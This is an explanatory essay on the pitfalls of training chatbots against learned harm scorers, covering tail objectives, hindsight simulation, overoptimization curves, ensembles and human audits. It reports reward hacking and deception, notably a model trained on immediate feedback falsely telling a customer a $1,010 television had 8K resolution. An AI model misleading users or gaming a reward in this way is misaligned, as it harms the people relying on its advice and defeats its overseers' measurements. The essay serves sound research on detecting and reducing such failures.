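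Sadness at parting isn't always harmful, since people also feel it in good relationships. But participants felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks went by, which makes their growing attachment look less healthy. None of this was visible in the first session, when the relationship-seeking versions looked best.

The evidence is weaker for periods longer than a month. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion platform Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were still heavily engaged reported lower well-being, which was mainly linked to spending less time with other people in person. The associations were small. The second survey measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being at the same time, so unhappy people may have withdrawn first and turned to the chatbot afterwards.

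### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Fang and colleagues also found that better-looking messages sometimes went with worse outcomes. Automated classifiers rated 47% of the text chatbot's messages as empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. The text chatbot also reminded users more often of the value of human contact and rarely ignored their boundaries. Yet at the same daily usage, people who used text ended up slightly more dependent than those who used either voice. The modes differed in other ways, and the advantage of the voices shrank or disappeared with heavy use. Still, a developer who chose the mode with the best messages would have picked the one with the most dependence at average use.

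Medical researchers know this problem from surrogate endpoints, measurements that stand in for an outcome that takes longer to observe. In the 1980s, doctors gave the drugs encainide and flecainide to heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats, because extra beats predict sudden death and the drugs suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether the drugs also saved lives. It admitted only patients whose extra beats had responded to treatment, so the surrogate had improved in all of them. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

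The drugs could themselves trigger fatal heart rhythms, which a count of extra beats did not capture. The statistician Ross Prentice wrote in 1989 that a surrogate is valid only if, among patients with the same value of the surrogate, the outcome does not depend on the treatment. Extra beats predicted death well in untreated patients, but that was not enough to make them a valid surrogate for these drugs.

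For a harm scorer, training is the treatment. Among conversations with the same score, delayed harm would have to be equally common whether the starting model or the trained policy wrote the replies. Suppose the starting model causes 5 units of delayed harm through bad advice, which the scorer detects, and 1 unit through dependence, which it doesn't. Training cuts the harm from bad advice to 2 units. If the new replies are warmer and raise the harm from dependence to 5 units, total harm rises from 6 to 7 while the score improves. This could happen even if the scorer predicted delayed harm accurately before training, because the policy has changed.

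### The worst conversations and the worst-off users

If harm builds up over many conversations, a developer could apply the tail objective to users instead. Suppose that 1,000 users have 30 conversations each:

| Users | Scores of their 30 conversations | Total per user |
|---|---|---|
| 690 | All 0.01 | 0.30 |
| 300 | One between 0.40 and 0.90, the rest 0.01 | 0.69 to 1.19 |
| 10 | All at one level between 0.04 and 0.08 | 1.20 to 2.40 |

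The worst 1% of the 30,000 conversations are the 300 that score 0.40 or more. One of the ten users in the last row has 30 conversations that each score 0.05, perhaps because the chatbot mildly encourages this person to rely on it every time. None of these conversations is near the tail, but their total of 1.50 puts the user among the worst 1% of users.

Let S be a user's total and t the total at which the worst 1% of users begins. CVaR over users is then E[ S | S ≥ t ], and its gradient weights every reply to a user in the tail by that user's excess, S − t. Here t is 1.20, so all 30 conversations of the user with a total of 1.50 get a weight of 0.30. The reply that scored 0.90 gets no weight, because the user who received it had no other bad conversations, so that user's total stayed below t. Optimizing over the tail of users can therefore catch mild, repeated harm that the tail of conversations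 leaves out, but it can also miss a single catastrophe.

A user's total also rises with the number of conversations, so someone with 200 harmless conversations scored at 0.01 each would total 2.00 and outrank most of the ten users. Averaging the scores would correct this, but it would also give someone with three mildly harmful conversations about the same score as someone with three hundred, even though heavy use may itself be part of the harm.

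Adding up scores changes which of the scorer's errors matter. If the errors in different conversations are independent, they partly cancel. An error with a standard deviation of 0.05 per conversation grows to only 0.27 over 30 conversations, whereas a consistent difference of 0.05, whether real or an error, grows to 1.50. The scorer might, for example, rate every conversation in a user's dialect 0.04 too high, the kind of bias that Perspective showed against African-American English. Thirty harmless conversations at a true level of 0.01 would then total 1.50, the same as the total for the user whom the chatbot encouraged to rely on it.

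### Following real users

Adding up conversation scores still captures only what the scorer found in the text. To include harm that comes later, a developer would have to follow users and measure how they fare. With 1,000 followed users and α = 1%, the gradient depends only on the ten users with the worst outcomes, or nine without the one at the threshold. If each of the nine had 30 conversations, training would make the replies in all 270 less likely, without any information about which of them did harm.

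Some of these people would also be in the tail for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, such as a bereavement or an illness. This is regressional Goodhart again, with unrelated events in people's lives as the error. Suppose that 5 in 1,000 users would go through a severe crisis anyway and the chatbot raises this to 6. Five of the six crises would then have happened without the chatbot, so they would give the developer no information about the policy. Just to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the 5% significance level, a developer would need about 86,000 users with the chatbot and as many without it.

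Following users also takes time. If each of the 300 steps in Lee and colleagues' training runs required a four-week wait for outcomes, a run would last 23 years. A developer could collect outcomes once and train on them repeatedly, but those outcomes would come from an older policy.

### Feedback after a simulated outcome

One way round the delay is to simulate what happens after the conversation. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which the evaluator sees a simulated outcome before giving feedback. In ordinary training from human feedback, the evaluator judges the conversation right after it ends, which favours whatever wins immediate approval, as *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) also argues.

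They distinguish two estimates of how much a conversation helped the user:

foresight value = expected benefit, given what the user believes after the conversation

hindsight value = expected benefit, given what a separate model predicts about the world

A chatbot can raise the foresight value by making the user too optimistic, because what the chatbot says affects the user's beliefs. The separate world model can predict the facts without using the chatbot's claims, so misleading the user doesn't improve the predicted outcome.

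Liang and colleagues tested this with chatbots that advised on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, a simulated customer chose among three products and had one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television. The chatbot had a table of prices and features that the customer couldn't see. The customer's utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

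Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customer and served as the world model. With immediate feedback, it compared two chatbots' service right after the conversations and purchase decisions. With partial hindsight, it was first shown whether the chosen product met the requirement. The researchers trained smaller models on 10,000 such comparisons for each task. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task, with satisfaction rescaled from −1 to 1.

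| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the 70-billion-parameter model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. The model had learned to make false claims. It told one customer that the cheapest television, at $1,010, had 8K resolution, although its table didn't specify the resolution. The model trained with hindsight recommended a suitable television at $1,438. Restaurant and course advice showed the same pattern.

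The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. Participants picked questions from a short menu, read replies that the model had written in advance, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5, and buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. All participants then rated the service again. Buyers could return the product, and a return counted as regret.

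| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were practically equal, so a developer who relied on them alone would have found no difference between a chatbot that misled its customers and one that mostly didn't. The true utilities differed by more than five standard errors, but this result comes from only ten shopping scenarios, which limits how far it generalizes, even to other purchases.

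Immediate feedback doesn't always push a model this far. Sharma and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering responses, and used a standard reward model to pick the best. Stronger selection barely changed the share of disempowering replies. That reward model was trained to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, whereas the simulated customers rated satisfaction. Picking among finished replies is also a milder form of optimization than training.

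### Is a simulated future another learned proxy?

The world model is also learned, so its predictions can be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that these errors do less damage if they are independent of what the chatbot says, because the policy then cannot exploit them. In support of this, training with the smaller world model still produced a positive true utility, even though that model simulated outcomes less accurately.

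This defence works for televisions, whose resolution doesn't depend on the conversation, but not for dependence or a reinforced delusion, which are effects of the conversation on the user. To predict these, a world model has to take the chatbot's replies as input, and training can then favour wordings for which the world model predicts a good outcome. The world model would in effect be a harm scorer that describes a predicted outcome before scoring it, and it could have false alarms and misses like any other scorer. Bad decisions fall between the two cases. A model can check whether a medicine is dangerous without seeing the chatbot's advice, but whether the user will take the medicine depends on how persuasive the advice was.

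Hindsight can also miss harm in simple cases. One chatbot trained with partial hindsight told a customer that only a $950 dishwasher had adjustable racks, although a $770 one had them too. The customer then learned that the purchase met the requirement and had no reason to complain. The utility was 770/950, or 0.81, but the feedback did not reflect the missing 0.19.

Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight approaches perfect feedback as the simulated period gets longer, but for slow harm that period may have to be very long. If each day counts γ times as much as the day before, a simulation that ends after day N leaves out a share γ^(N+1) of the total weight. Ending after day 30 leaves out 4% with γ = 0.9 and 73% with γ = 0.99, which gives more weight to the distant future.

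For a tail objective, the simulation must also produce rare outcomes at the right rate. If a conversation leads to disaster for one user in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 simulated futures to have a 95% chance of seeing the disaster at least once. Liang and colleagues trained on ordinary comparisons, where the rate of rare outcomes matters less. They also tested typical behaviour when they compared the simulated customer with people. The model's preference matched the majority's in all ten scenarios, and its purchases matched people's in 95% of cases. Ten matches out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 74%, and the comparison didn't measure how vulnerable users fare months later.

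Work on simulated users in other fields suggests similar caution. *UserProxyBench* (2026) compares seven language models as simulated users in tests of AI agents. When a simulated user volunteered too much information, the same agent completed its tasks with, on average, about one fewer tool call and 0.25 fewer questions. The agent received the same reward for gathering less information, so training with that simulated user would reinforce a habit that could fail with real people. *UserProxyBench* did not train any agents to test this.

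*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains recommendation policies on simulated user feedback. Its simulator responds sensibly when the researchers change a user's history from good ratings to bad ones, but they call it a useful proxy for reward, not an oracle. It also predicts engagement, which in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues was highest at the start for chatbots that brought no lasting benefit.

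## Which changes to the objective or the scorer reduce the problem?

Most remedies for a scorer's errors target false alarms or misses. They do little about delayed harm, because detecting it requires information from after the conversation, such as hindsight feedback. Optimizing less helps somewhat, because a policy that stays close to its starting model has fewer chances to pick up new faults of any kind, including ones that appear only later.

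### Overoptimization curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far a policy can be optimized against a learned scorer before the scores become unreliable. Because human labels were too expensive, a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of replies instead. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, then optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked the policy's score from the gold model.

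The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score under reinforcement learning followed

gold gain = d × (a − b log d),

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks where log d = a/b − 1 and is back to zero where log d = a/b. The second point is 2.7 times as far from the start in d, or about 7.4 times in KL divergence. Larger proxies had a smaller b, which moves the peak further out.

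A KL penalty worked like early stopping in these experiments. It ended the policy's drift from the starting model sooner, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without a penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings, and later work suggests that the training path also matters. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) tested periodic resets, in which the current policy replaces the starting model as the reference for the penalty. In theory, k stages with penalty β end at the same policy as one stage with penalty β/k. The proxy rewards were similar, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets.

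More training data for the proxy helps, with sharply diminishing returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and found that the peak gold reward grew in line with √(log M), which rises by only 40% over that range. A fit to log M was almost as good. For judges that write out their verdicts, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found higher peaks with larger judges and larger policies, across 16 configurations without repeated seeds.

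A scorer's error does damage when it favours some replies over others. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example of an error that doesn't produce a peak, in which the score is wrong by the same constant everywhere and still ranks every reply correctly. CVaR training would also be unaffected, because the constant raises the tail threshold as much as the scores.

A developer training on a harm score has no gold model, so they would have to use an independent judge to locate the peak and track missed harm separately from the total. Early stopping also does not reduce the false alarms in the first batch.

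### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

Whether a KL penalty can protect the true goal depends partly on how often the scorer makes enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the reward as true utility plus an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose a policy starts giving replies whose error exceeds t, and does so with probability 1/t. This raises its average reward by about 1 or more, whatever t is. The cost in KL divergence depends on how rare such replies were in the starting model:

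| Starting probability of an error above t | KL cost at t = 100 | KL cost at t = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/t³ (heavy tail) | 0.08 | 0.002 |
| e^−t (light tail) | 0.94 | 1.00 |

When the reward's error is heavy-tailed, a policy can earn the same average reward with less drift from the starting model by making its extreme replies rarer and more extreme. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies then earn an arbitrarily high reward with almost no drift and no more true utility than the starting model, which they call catastrophic Goodhart. If error and utility are instead independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true utility grows without bound as the penalty on drift weakens.

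Scoring harm as a probability between 0 and 1 rules out the catastrophic case, because the reward is the negative of the harm score and no reply can earn more than 0. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) also credits keeping the reward between 0 and 1 with more stable training. But Kwa and colleagues point out that a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to take huge losses into account. For the same reason, a scorer that gives 1 to both an insult and advice that kills someone provides no incentive to prevent the death first.

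Cost models can have unbounded outputs, and the one that Chittepu and colleagues used was not confined to the range from 0 to 1. If such a model gave some odd text a cost of −1,000, a policy trained on average cost could improve its objective by occasionally producing that text. CVaR prevents this, because a few extremely low costs don't change the average of the highest ones. But CVaR gives more weight to errors that make the cost far too high. Suppose that one reply in 100,000 is harmless but has a cost of 1 million. It adds 10 to the average cost and 1,000 to CVaR at α = 1%. The policy can eliminate that reply with a KL divergence of only 0.00001, which greatly improves the objective without changing true harm.

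Tests of two preference reward models suggest that their rewards have light tails. On 16,000 texts written by a chat model, the rewards of the 7-billion-parameter Starling model were roughly normally distributed. An algorithm that searched for high-reward text found nothing worth exploiting, since using the best text it found in 1% of replies would have increased KL divergence by 13 units and reward by only about 0.02. Nobody appears to have run the same tests on cost models for harm.

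Light-tailed errors can still cause the problem if they depend on the true value. In one counterexample, the scorer is exact for very good and very bad replies but noisy for those within one standard deviation of the average. The highest scores then all go to replies in that middle range, so stronger selection keeps choosing them. Kwa and colleagues think some kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall. A different penalty might help with heavy tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in the probability of rare replies more heavily, prevents unlimited reward inflation under certain assumptions about the tail. This change also doesn't remove ordinary false alarms and misses.

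### A larger α or a mixed objective

A developer who finds the tail full of false alarms could look at a larger share of conversations. Suppose 100,000 conversations fall into five groups. The last three columns give each group's share of the total CVaR weight, which depends on how far scores exceed the threshold.

| Group | Number | Score | α = 0.5% | α = 1% | α = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
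| False alarms | 400 | 0.9 | 100% | 80% | 14% |
| Severe harm | 100 | 0.8 | 0% | 17% | 3% |
| Severe harm, underrated | 100 | 0.4 | 0% | 3% | 1% |
| Mild harm | 9,400 | 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| Harmless | 90,000 | 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Raising α from 1% to 20% cuts false alarms' share of the weight from 80% to 14%, but it also cuts severe harm's share from 20% to 4%. Most of the weight then goes to mild harm, which a tail objective is meant to ignore. Each severe case also gets less weight, because the gradient divides by α. A severe conversation scored 0.8 has a weight of 0.5/0.01 = 50 at α = 1% and 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 at α = 20%. If the KL penalty is unchanged, the training pressure to prevent that conversation is 14 times weaker relative to the penalty.

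The table also shows that a very small α can be the worst choice, even though scores between 0 and 1 rule out the power-law false alarms that El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn about.

Mixing the two objectives avoids an all-or-nothing choice:

λ × average score + (1 − λ) × CVaR.

In the example with α = 1%, an equal mix (λ = 0.5) puts 93% of the weight on the tail part, because CVaR's total weight is 13 times that of the average. The two parts have equal weight at λ = 0.93, where false alarms get 47% of the total weight, severe harm 12% and mild harm 41%.

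Combining the average score with the tail objective can also help with misses, which are harmful replies that the classifier scores low. The average term still favours a reply scored 0.01 over one scored 0.05. As with probability rewards, this helps only if such small differences reflect harm.

The evidence for mixing comes from a small experiment by Chittepu and colleagues, in which an independent judge favoured moderate tail weights. This is a reason to try a mix, but it doesn't identify the best one. A gradual risk schedule passes through similar mixtures during training but ends by optimizing only the tail.

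### Penalizing unreliable estimates of CVaR

Portfolio theory offers another change to the objective. El Karoui and colleagues call it performance-based regularization. The investor still minimizes estimated CVaR but rejects portfolios for which the estimate is too uncertain. With n observations, the variance of the estimate is approximately

variance of the excesses over the threshold / (n × α²),

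where observations below the threshold count as an excess of zero.

Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 conversations and α = 1%. Under one policy, 100 conversations exceed the threshold by 0.1 each, and under another, ten exceed it by 1.0 each. Both policies add 0.1 to CVaR, but the standard error of the estimate is 0.010 for the first and 0.032 for the second, so the penalty favours the first. The developer wants this if the ten extreme conversations are catastrophes, but if they are false alarms, the penalty pushes the policy even harder to avoid harmless text.

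In simulations, El Karoui and colleagues found that the method brought portfolios closer, on average, to the best achievable combinations of risk and return, with less variation between samples. It did this by reducing the effect of sampling noise and did not correct the measure itself, so it would do little for a chatbot developer who can score more conversations.

They also propose a shortcut for returns with an elliptical distribution, such as the normal. For these distributions, CVaR is a weighted sum of the mean and the standard deviation, so investors can estimate risk from all their data instead of only the worst few days. Harm scores don't fit this assumption, because most are near zero and a few are near the top. Ordinary conversations also provide little information about the rare disastrous ones.

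### Ensembles and errors that scorers share

The remaining remedies change the scores themselves. An ensemble combines several scorers, and the rule for combining them determines which error it reduces. Suppose that each of three scorers misses 10% of harmful conversations and flags 1% of harmless ones, with independent errors:

| Rule for flagging | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One scorer alone | 10% | 1% |
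| Any of the three flags | 0.1% | 3% |
| At least two flag | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| All three flag | 27% | 0.0001% |

The cautious rule is to flag a conversation if any scorer flags it, which nearly eliminates misses. But if one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, this rule raises the share of flags that are wrong from 92% to 97%, and a tail objective trains on those flags. A majority vote reduces both misses and false alarms, but only to the extent that the scorers' errors are independent. The confident misses of Jev and Llama-Guard-3 were not independent.

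*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking, but some hacks survived because every member made the same kind of error. Ensembles worked better when their members differed from pretraining onward than when only their fine-tuning differed. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on maths problems against several evaluators at once. Late in training, the ensemble's reward kept rising while true accuracy fell, as also happened with a single evaluator.

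*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) used up to five judges to pick the best of 32 answers to maths problems. The panel of five picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). No alternative way of combining the scores, including taking the lowest, clearly beat the plain average.

Averaging reduces only the part of each judge's error that the others don't share, so adding judges helps only up to a point. If errors have an average correlation of 0.2, the effective number of independent judges is 2.8 for a panel of five and 4.8 for a panel of a hundred, and it can't exceed five for a panel of any size.

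Disagreement between judges measures only the part of their error that averaging already reduces. Suppose that three judges all rate a conversation's harm at 0.1. The correct score may be 0.1, or it may be 0.9, with each judge 0.8 too low. The scores are identical in both cases, so nothing a developer calculates from them can distinguish the two. Afrin and Shihab prove in general that scores alone can't reveal shared errors, because raising the true value and lowering every judge's error by the same amount leaves all scores unchanged. Finding such errors takes evidence from outside the panel.

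If a single stronger judge serves as the reference, its random errors look like errors that all the other judges share. Two references with unrelated errors would solve this in theory, but such pairs are hard to find. The rankings from the study's two reference models had a correlation of 0.42 on maths answers and −0.21 on answers to open-ended prompts. Treating judges' votes as independent can also make a safety gain look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues report that in up to 28% of their comparisons between two systems, a significant difference lost its significance once they accounted for shared errors.

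### Conservative scores

A conservative, or pessimistic, scorer rates a reply as worse when its estimate is uncertain. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes a reward model to be pessimistic and reports that policies trained on it needed no KL penalty to avoid reward hacking. For harm, the equivalent is to add a margin for uncertainty to the harm score, which makes it harder for the policy to lower that score by using unfamiliar wording.

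Adding a margin for uncertainty to the harm score works badly with a tail objective. If the score is the estimated harm plus twice its uncertainty, a harmless reply with an estimate of 0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.3 scores 0.7. The worst-scoring 1% would then contain many conversations that are unusual but harmless, such as those in a minority dialect. The margin therefore reduces misses but increases false alarms. It also can't help when a harmful reply gets a low estimate with little uncertainty, because the margin is then small.

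### Relabelling and harder training examples

To keep up with a changing policy, developers can label its current replies and retrain the scorer on them. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. If k rounds of retraining divide the total distance d equally, the final gold score rises by

b × d × log k.

Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so going from four rounds to eight adds no more than going from one to two. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports diminishing gains from repeated retraining. The formula assumes, among other simplifications, that a and b stay constant between rounds. It also implies that retraining does not affect regressional Goodhart, because the loss from ordinary noise is part of a. In harm training, relabelling should help most with misses that appear as the policy changes, if the labelled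 replies include ones the scorer passed.

The best replies to label are those where scoring errors do the most damage. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a policy trained on the average reward with a KL penalty of weight β. If the original policy's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the trained policy draws 63% of its replies from the original policy's best-scored tenth and less than 0.01% from its worst-scored tenth. Errors among the best-scored replies therefore matter far more than errors among the worst-scored.

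The replies a harm scorer rates best are those with the lowest harm scores. The tail in the paper's title is therefore the low-score end, where the misses are, while CVaR covers the high-score end. With a pure CVaR objective, the scorer mainly has to score severe harm above the threshold and doesn't need to rank safe replies finely.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with rubrics, lists of criteria that a language model checks one by one. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, then compared strong answers and added criteria to tell them apart. For a patient with serious symptoms, one added criterion was that the answer must mention urgent imaging. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on each kind of rubric and compared it with a stronger version of the same model on health questions:

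| Rubric | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt only | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Refined with one pair of great answers | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Refined with four pairs of great, diverse answers | 34.4% | 0.351 |

Refining the rubrics delayed overoptimization but didn't prevent it. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the wins. This was a deliberate choice that removes any mismatch between the two, but it means the win rates aren't fully independent of the rubrics. HealthBench, whose criteria come from experts, showed a smaller gain in the same direction. Both the win rates and HealthBench measure the quality of answers. To adapt the method to harm, labellers would compare replies that the scorer rates as equally safe, although one of them is harmful, and identify what distinguishes them. This should reduce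 the number of harmful replies the scorer misses, but none of these studies tried it.

### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

A scorer that uses little compute can handle easy cases and pass the rest to a better judge. Xu, Lu and colleagues (*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, 2025) trained a model that compares two replies and estimates how unfamiliar the pair is. They sent unfamiliar pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. On RewardBench, a test of reward models, sending 42.5% of pairs raised average accuracy from 87.3% to 91.6%, while sending the same number at random raised it to 89.1%.

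The safety questions were an exception. Routing by uncertainty raised accuracy there only from 89.4% to 90.0%, while random routing reached 91.6%. DeepSeek-R1 alone scored 91.1%, so there was little to gain, and some of the difference may be chance. On a second benchmark, routing by uncertainty beat random routing on safety, 92.7% to 91.6%. Xu and colleagues also trained chat models with the method and saw modest improvements on general benchmarks, but they didn't test those models for harm.

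Routing sends only the first judge's uncertain cases to a stronger judge, so it doesn't correct confident errors, and the stronger judge may repeat the uncertain ones. When Rao and Callison-Burch simulated the scheme with Jev as the first judge, it beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with the best cut-offs chosen in hindsight. Because the language models made so many of the same errors as Jev, the scheme saved money more than it improved accuracy.

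With a tail objective, it may be better to choose conversations for rechecking by their influence on the harm gradient than by the scorer's uncertainty. At α = 1%, only one conversation in a hundred affects that gradient, so it is practical to have a strong judge recheck everything near or above the threshold. In the earlier example with a million conversations, the scorer flagged 900 harmful and 9,990 harmless ones. A second judge with the same error rates and independent errors would confirm 810 of the harmful flags and about 100 of the harmless ones, raising the share of correct flags from 8% to 89%. If the second judge instead repeated half of the scorer's false alarms, the share would reach only 14%. In either case, rechecking can't recover harmful conversations that scored too low to be rechecked.

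### Auditing flagged and passed conversations

Human reviewers can supply the outside evidence that a panel of scorers lacks, but an audit needs separate samples of flagged and passed conversations, with the flagged sample drawn from the conversations that influence training. In the same example, reviewers who read 300 flagged conversations would find about 25 harmful ones and learn that most flags are wrong, but they wouldn't learn whether the 989,110 passed conversations contained 100 harmful ones or 10,000. Reading only passed conversations wouldn't show them that false alarms receive 92% of the training weight. A single random sample of all conversations would be inefficient, because 3,000 conversations would include only about 33 flagged ones.

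The flagged sample can be small. With 200 conversations, the share of false alarms is known to within about 7 percentage points. Misses require many more. If one passed conversation in 1,000 is harmful, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one is

1 − 0.999ⁿ,

which reaches 95% at n ≈ 3,000. Other aims cost more:

| Aim, for misses at a rate of 1 in 1,000 | Passed conversations to label |
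|---|---|
| 95% chance of finding at least one | 3,000 |
| The same, if reviewers recognize only half of the harm | 6,000 |
| Estimating the rate to within half its value | 15,000 |
| 80% chance of noticing that the rate has doubled | 23,500 before and 23,500 after |

Finding no miss among 3,000 conversations means only that the miss rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. In ten million passed conversations, that would still allow up to 10,000 misses. If reviewers wrongly judge 1% of harmless conversations harmful, the sample yields about 30 mistaken reports alongside the three real misses expected at a rate of 1 in 1,000, so other reviewers have to check every report. Formal guarantees require even more labelling. Afrin and Shihab derived an upper limit on the error that a search could exploit, but with 80 labelled pairs it was too loose to be informative. They estimate that a useful limit would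 need about 100,000 pairs.

A second scorer can reduce the labelling needed to find harmful conversations that the first scorer missed, but only those that the second scorer catches. Suppose that 100,000 passed conversations contain 100 misses, and a second scorer flags 2,000 of the conversations, including 50 of the misses. Labelling 1,000 of the flagged conversations would uncover about 25 misses. The other 50 misses are among the 98,000 conversations that both scorers passed, and reviewers would have to read nearly 6,000 of these for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

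Audits have to continue during training, because the policy's replies change. If a developer uses the labels to retrain the scorer, the next audit needs newly sampled conversations. Otherwise, it would test the scorer on the same data used to train it.
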